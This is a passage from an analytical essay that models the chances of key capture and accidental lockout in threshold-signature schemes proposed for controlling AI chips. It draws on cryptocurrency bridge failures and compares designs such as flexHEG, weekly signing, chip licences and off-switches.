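The threshold is a fraction of the total number of keys. The number a measures how quickly a higher threshold locks out the owner, and b measures how quickly it keeps out an attacker. If a is 1 and b is 2.5, the best threshold is about 0.77, or roughly 7-of-9. Under this model, an owner who improves key storage should, surprisingly, choose a higher threshold. But the model assumes that the owner's access and the attacker's access are independent, so it doesn't cover shared failures.

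Designers could also give keys different roles. *Asynchronous Authentication* (2023) calculates failure rates for combinations of keys that owners can lose, leak or have stolen. Adding two keys that leak easily but are otherwise reliable reduces the chance of failure by about a factor of ten. These weak keys can help because the system can require them in addition to the others. If an attacker must also obtain two keys that each leak 30% of the time, the attacker's chance of success falls to 9% of what it was. A chip-licensing group could use keys with so many backup copies that nobody is likely to lose them.

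### The chance of a lockout

The same formula gives the chance of a lockout if p is the chance that a signer is unavailable and n − k + 1 is the number of unavailable signers needed to cause one. If each signer has a 5% chance of becoming unavailable during a year, a 3-of-3 group has about a 14% chance of a lockout that year, and a 2-of-3 group has about a 0.7% chance.

With frequent deadlines, even very reliable signers can cause a lockout. Suppose that each body in Buterin's weekly 3-of-3 scheme misses only 0.1% of its deadlines, or about one in 19 years. The three bodies have 156 deadlines a year between them, and a single miss causes a lockout, so the yearly chance of one is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶, or about 14%. Under a 2-of-3 rule it would be 0.016% if misses were independent. As with capture, a common cause would be the larger risk. If something kept all three bodies from signing in one week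 out of 10,000, the yearly chance of a lockout would be about 0.5%.

The flexHEG proposals let some of the approvers extend the current rules when they can't all agree on new ones. With five approvers, any three of whom can grant an extension, and a 5% chance that each one refuses or disappears:

- the group is unable to change the rules, or repair a flaw in them, in 23% of years
- the chips lock in 0.12% of years

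If each approver also has a 5% chance of being captured, an attacker gets a secret extension in 0.12% of years, because that also takes three approvers. The chance of capturing all five, which would let the attacker rewrite the rules, is about one in three million, far lower than the chance of any common-cause failure.

When machines issue licences continuously, the risk is an outage rather than a missed meeting. Suppose all of a group's signing machines go down together once a year, for six hours on average, and outage lengths follow an exponential distribution. The chance that an outage lasts more than 12 hours, long enough to stop every chip with a half-day licence, is about 14%, and the chance that it lasts more than three days is about one in 160,000. Petrie suggests licences that last for days to allow time to restore communications, and this calculation supports him. It probably understates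 the chance of very long outages, though, because wars and earthquakes don't follow the same pattern as software crashes.

### Parts outside the signing group

So far the model covers only the signers, but a weakness in another part of the scheme could also break it. *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020) treats the everyday, recovery and fee-paying wallets of a bitcoin storage system as separate k-of-n groups, each with its own limits.

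An AI chip could be assessed in the same way. If a 5-of-9 group has a 1% yearly risk of capture, and the single manufacturer's key that controls the firmware has a 5% risk, the combined risk is about 6%. Eliminating the group's risk would lower this only to 5%, while putting the firmware under the same group would lower it to about 1%.

The processor that checks signatures is another such part. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing several processors from different manufacturers and comparing their results. Suppose each has a 1% chance of a flaw that makes it accept bad signatures. If two processors must agree, the chip accepts a bad signature only if both are flawed, and the chance of that is 0.01%. But if each also has a 1% chance of breaking down, the chip has about a 2% chance of locking. With three processors and a majority vote, the chance of accepting a bad signature and the chance of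 locking are each about 0.03%. These figures again assume independent flaws, which is more plausible if the manufacturers are in rival countries than if they all bought the same design.

### Adjusting the cryptocurrency record

The bridge record gives some support for the assumed 1% risk of a shared failure. Of the 12 captured groups counted earlier, nine reportedly had enough keys under one operator, or stored in one place, for a single break-in to capture the group. A well-designed chip-licensing group would avoid that. The other three captures, over an assumed 331 group-years, give a rate of 0.9% a year. The lower guess for the number of bridge groups raises the rate to 1.8%, and the higher guess reduces it to 0.3%. These rates are probably too low for groups with separate members, because the group-years include many groups without them.

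Starting from about 1%, the estimate for AI chips has to allow for several differences. The multipliers here are judgements, not measurements:

| Difference from a cryptocurrency bridge | Effect | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| More state attackers | capture more likely | 2 to 5 |
| No money to carry off | capture less likely | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| AI finds software flaws faster | capture probably more likely | 1 to 3 |
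| Physical inspection | capture less likely | 0.5 to 1 |
| Signing a few times a year | capture less likely | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Signing once a week | capture slightly less likely | 0.5 to 1 |
| Continuous signing by machines | little change | 1 |
| Licences that expire | shorter damage | none |
| Keys that nobody can replace | longer damage | none |

**State attackers.** North Korea already attacks bridges, so state attackers raise the estimate less than they would if bridges had faced only criminals. But a chip-licensing group might face several stronger states, some of which could also compel signers. Ansari argues that states can break into individual chips but can't economically break into thousands, and considers a backdoor inserted during manufacturing the more serious danger. If physical attacks are that expensive, a state has more reason to target the signatures.

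A threshold signature scheme for AI hardware control holds no money to steal. This rules out most criminals, but not the attacker that Petrie mainly designs against, a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion.

**Inspection.** Aarne and Petrie propose thorough tests of about one in every 1,000 finished flexHEG devices. If m devices are bad and inspectors sample a fraction s of all devices, the chance of finding at least one bad device is:

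1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

For 1,000 bad devices this comes to 63%. (Their footnote describes the formula as the chance of finding none, but the 63% is correct.)

Inspectors could use the same method to find forged licences by comparing the licences on a sample of chips with the group's log of licences issued. If they sampled one chip in 1,000, they would have a 10% chance of finding a scheme with 100 wrongly licensed chips, and would almost certainly find one with 10,000, which is the scale of misuse that Petrie's off-switches are meant to prevent. However, this works only for chips at places the inspectors can visit. For hidden data centres, Aarne and Petrie rely partly on intelligence agencies.

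Whether a scheme expires and whether its keys can be replaced don't change the chance of a capture by much, but together they largely determine how long the damage lasts. Suppose a scheme runs for five years with a 1% yearly chance that somebody obtains the private key. If the group can replace the key on every chip within four weeks, the expected time under a stolen key is 1.4 days over the five years. If nobody can replace it, the expected time is about 45 days.

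### A race to find software flaws

AI affects both attackers and defenders, and the net effect depends on who finds a flaw first. Suppose the signers' shared software contains one serious flaw. Attackers find it at a rate of a per year, and defenders find and repair it at a rate of d per year. The chance that attackers win within t years is:

a/(a + d) × (1 − e^(−(a + d)t))

Over five years, with invented rates, the results are:

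| | Attackers' yearly rate | Defenders' yearly rate | Chance that attackers find it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1% | 9% | 3.9% |
| AI makes both ten times faster | 10% | 90% | 9.9% |
| AI helps only attackers | 10% | 9% | 32% |
| AI helps only defenders | 1% | 90% | 1.1% |

If both sides speed up equally, attackers are no more likely to win in the long run. Their chance of winning eventually reaches 10% in both of the first two rows. But the outcome is decided sooner, so more of the risk falls within the life of the scheme. The multiplier of 1 to 3 assumes that defenders roughly keep up.

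Defenders can search the software for the flaw before any chip depends on it. At the faster rate, a year of searching would give them a 59% chance of finding and removing it.

Defenders have to fix a flaw as well as find it. THORChain's signing library stayed vulnerable for years after the library's original developers had published fixes, so the defenders' rate there was close to zero regardless of their tools for finding flaws. For a chip's fixed circuit, the rate is zero because the circuit can't be changed after manufacture. If nobody can repair the flaw, the chance that attackers find it within five years is 4.9% at the slower rate and 39% at the faster one. This is a strong argument for formally verifying the signature-checking circuit before manufacturing it.

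### Estimates for the main designs

Multiplying the starting figure of 1% by the lowest and highest values gives a range for each design. The middle figure is the geometric mean of the two ends, which is the square root of their product. All the ranges assume separate signers, with no single operator or government controlling k of them.

| Design | Chance of capture in a year | Middle | Main influence on the result |
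|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG rule changes, about four a year | 0.04% to 4% | 0.4% | shared tools for reviewing and signing firmware |
| Buterin's weekly signature | 0.1% to 8% | 0.9% | shared software; for lockout, the 3-of-3 rule |
| Licences for each chip | 0.2% to 8% | 1.2% | signing machines online, plus the firmware key |
| Off-switches with a signing group | 0.2% to 8% | 1.2% | signing machines online, and keys nobody can replace |

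The risk is harder to estimate for the training-run approvals that Sastry and colleagues describe. If there are only a few runs a year, the figures for flexHEG rule changes are a reasonable guide to the risk of stolen keys. But hardly any of the cases behind the starting rate involve deceived signers, and none of the multipliers accounts for the risk that a developer lies about the model.

The ranges overlap so much that they only weakly support ranking the designs by chance of capture. The case for preferring rare signing is moderately good, but the model gives no evidence that it makes a group a hundred times safer.

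The designs differ more clearly in how long the damage lasts. A single wrongful chip licence does damage for about six days, while a stolen off-switch key does damage for the life of the chips. A flexHEG update that replaced the list of signers could do damage for just as long.

Two of the designs look riskier as published than in this table. Petrie's detailed off-switch design has a single authority, so its risk equals that authority's own risk, which is 5% with the earlier input. His 2024 licensing design leaves control of the firmware to the manufacturer's key, which would bring the total risk to about 6%.

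The 3-of-3 weekly scheme seems by far the most likely to stop all chips by accident, with a chance of about 14% a year even if its signers are very punctual. The flexHEG arrangement rarely locks the chips but often prevents repairs. A 5-of-9 licensing group should seldom lose its keys, so its main lockout risk is a shared outage that lasts longer than the licences.

The main technical analyses give no probabilities to check these figures against. Ansari's threat analysis sorts attackers into three tiers, from commercial firms to states, and Petrie's lists of threats match each attack with countermeasures.

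### Are the cases too different to compare?

A sceptic could reject the starting figure of 1% altogether. Young companies ran most of the captured bridges and kept their keys online. A treaty organization would have armed guards, security-cleared staff and help from intelligence agencies. But it would also face attacks that no bridge has faced, such as an order from a member government. No group of governments has ever controlled AI chips this way, so the right multipliers could be far above or below the ranges given here.

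ICANN's root key might be a closer comparison, and nobody is publicly known to have misused it in about 16 years of ceremonies. But we can learn very little from one group's record. Even if the yearly risk of capture were 17%, there would be a 5% chance of no capture in 16 years.

The objection is convincing when applied to the percentages. If the starting figure is ten times too high, every range in the table of designs is also ten times too high. A government should not base a treaty on the difference between 0.4% and 1.2%.

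This objection is much weaker against the comparisons. If an attacker needs five keys and one operator holds four, that operator's security matters more than anyone else's, whether the keys control coins or chips. A higher threshold also adds almost no protection when the keys share a flaw, at any plausible rate of shared failure. If that rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, raising the threshold from five to seven would lower the total risk only from 0.103% to 0.100%. The nuclear industry also found common-cause failures important enough to model separately, although theft was not a concern and its equipment has nothing to do with cryptocurrency.

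The lockout figures depend only on how reliably institutions meet deadlines, not on cryptocurrency. A future group could measure this reliability by signing test messages before any chip relied on its signatures. But even if three bodies met every weekly deadline for a year, their true failure rate could be as high as 1.9%. To show with 95% confidence that it was below 0.1%, they would have to meet every weekly deadline for about 19 years.
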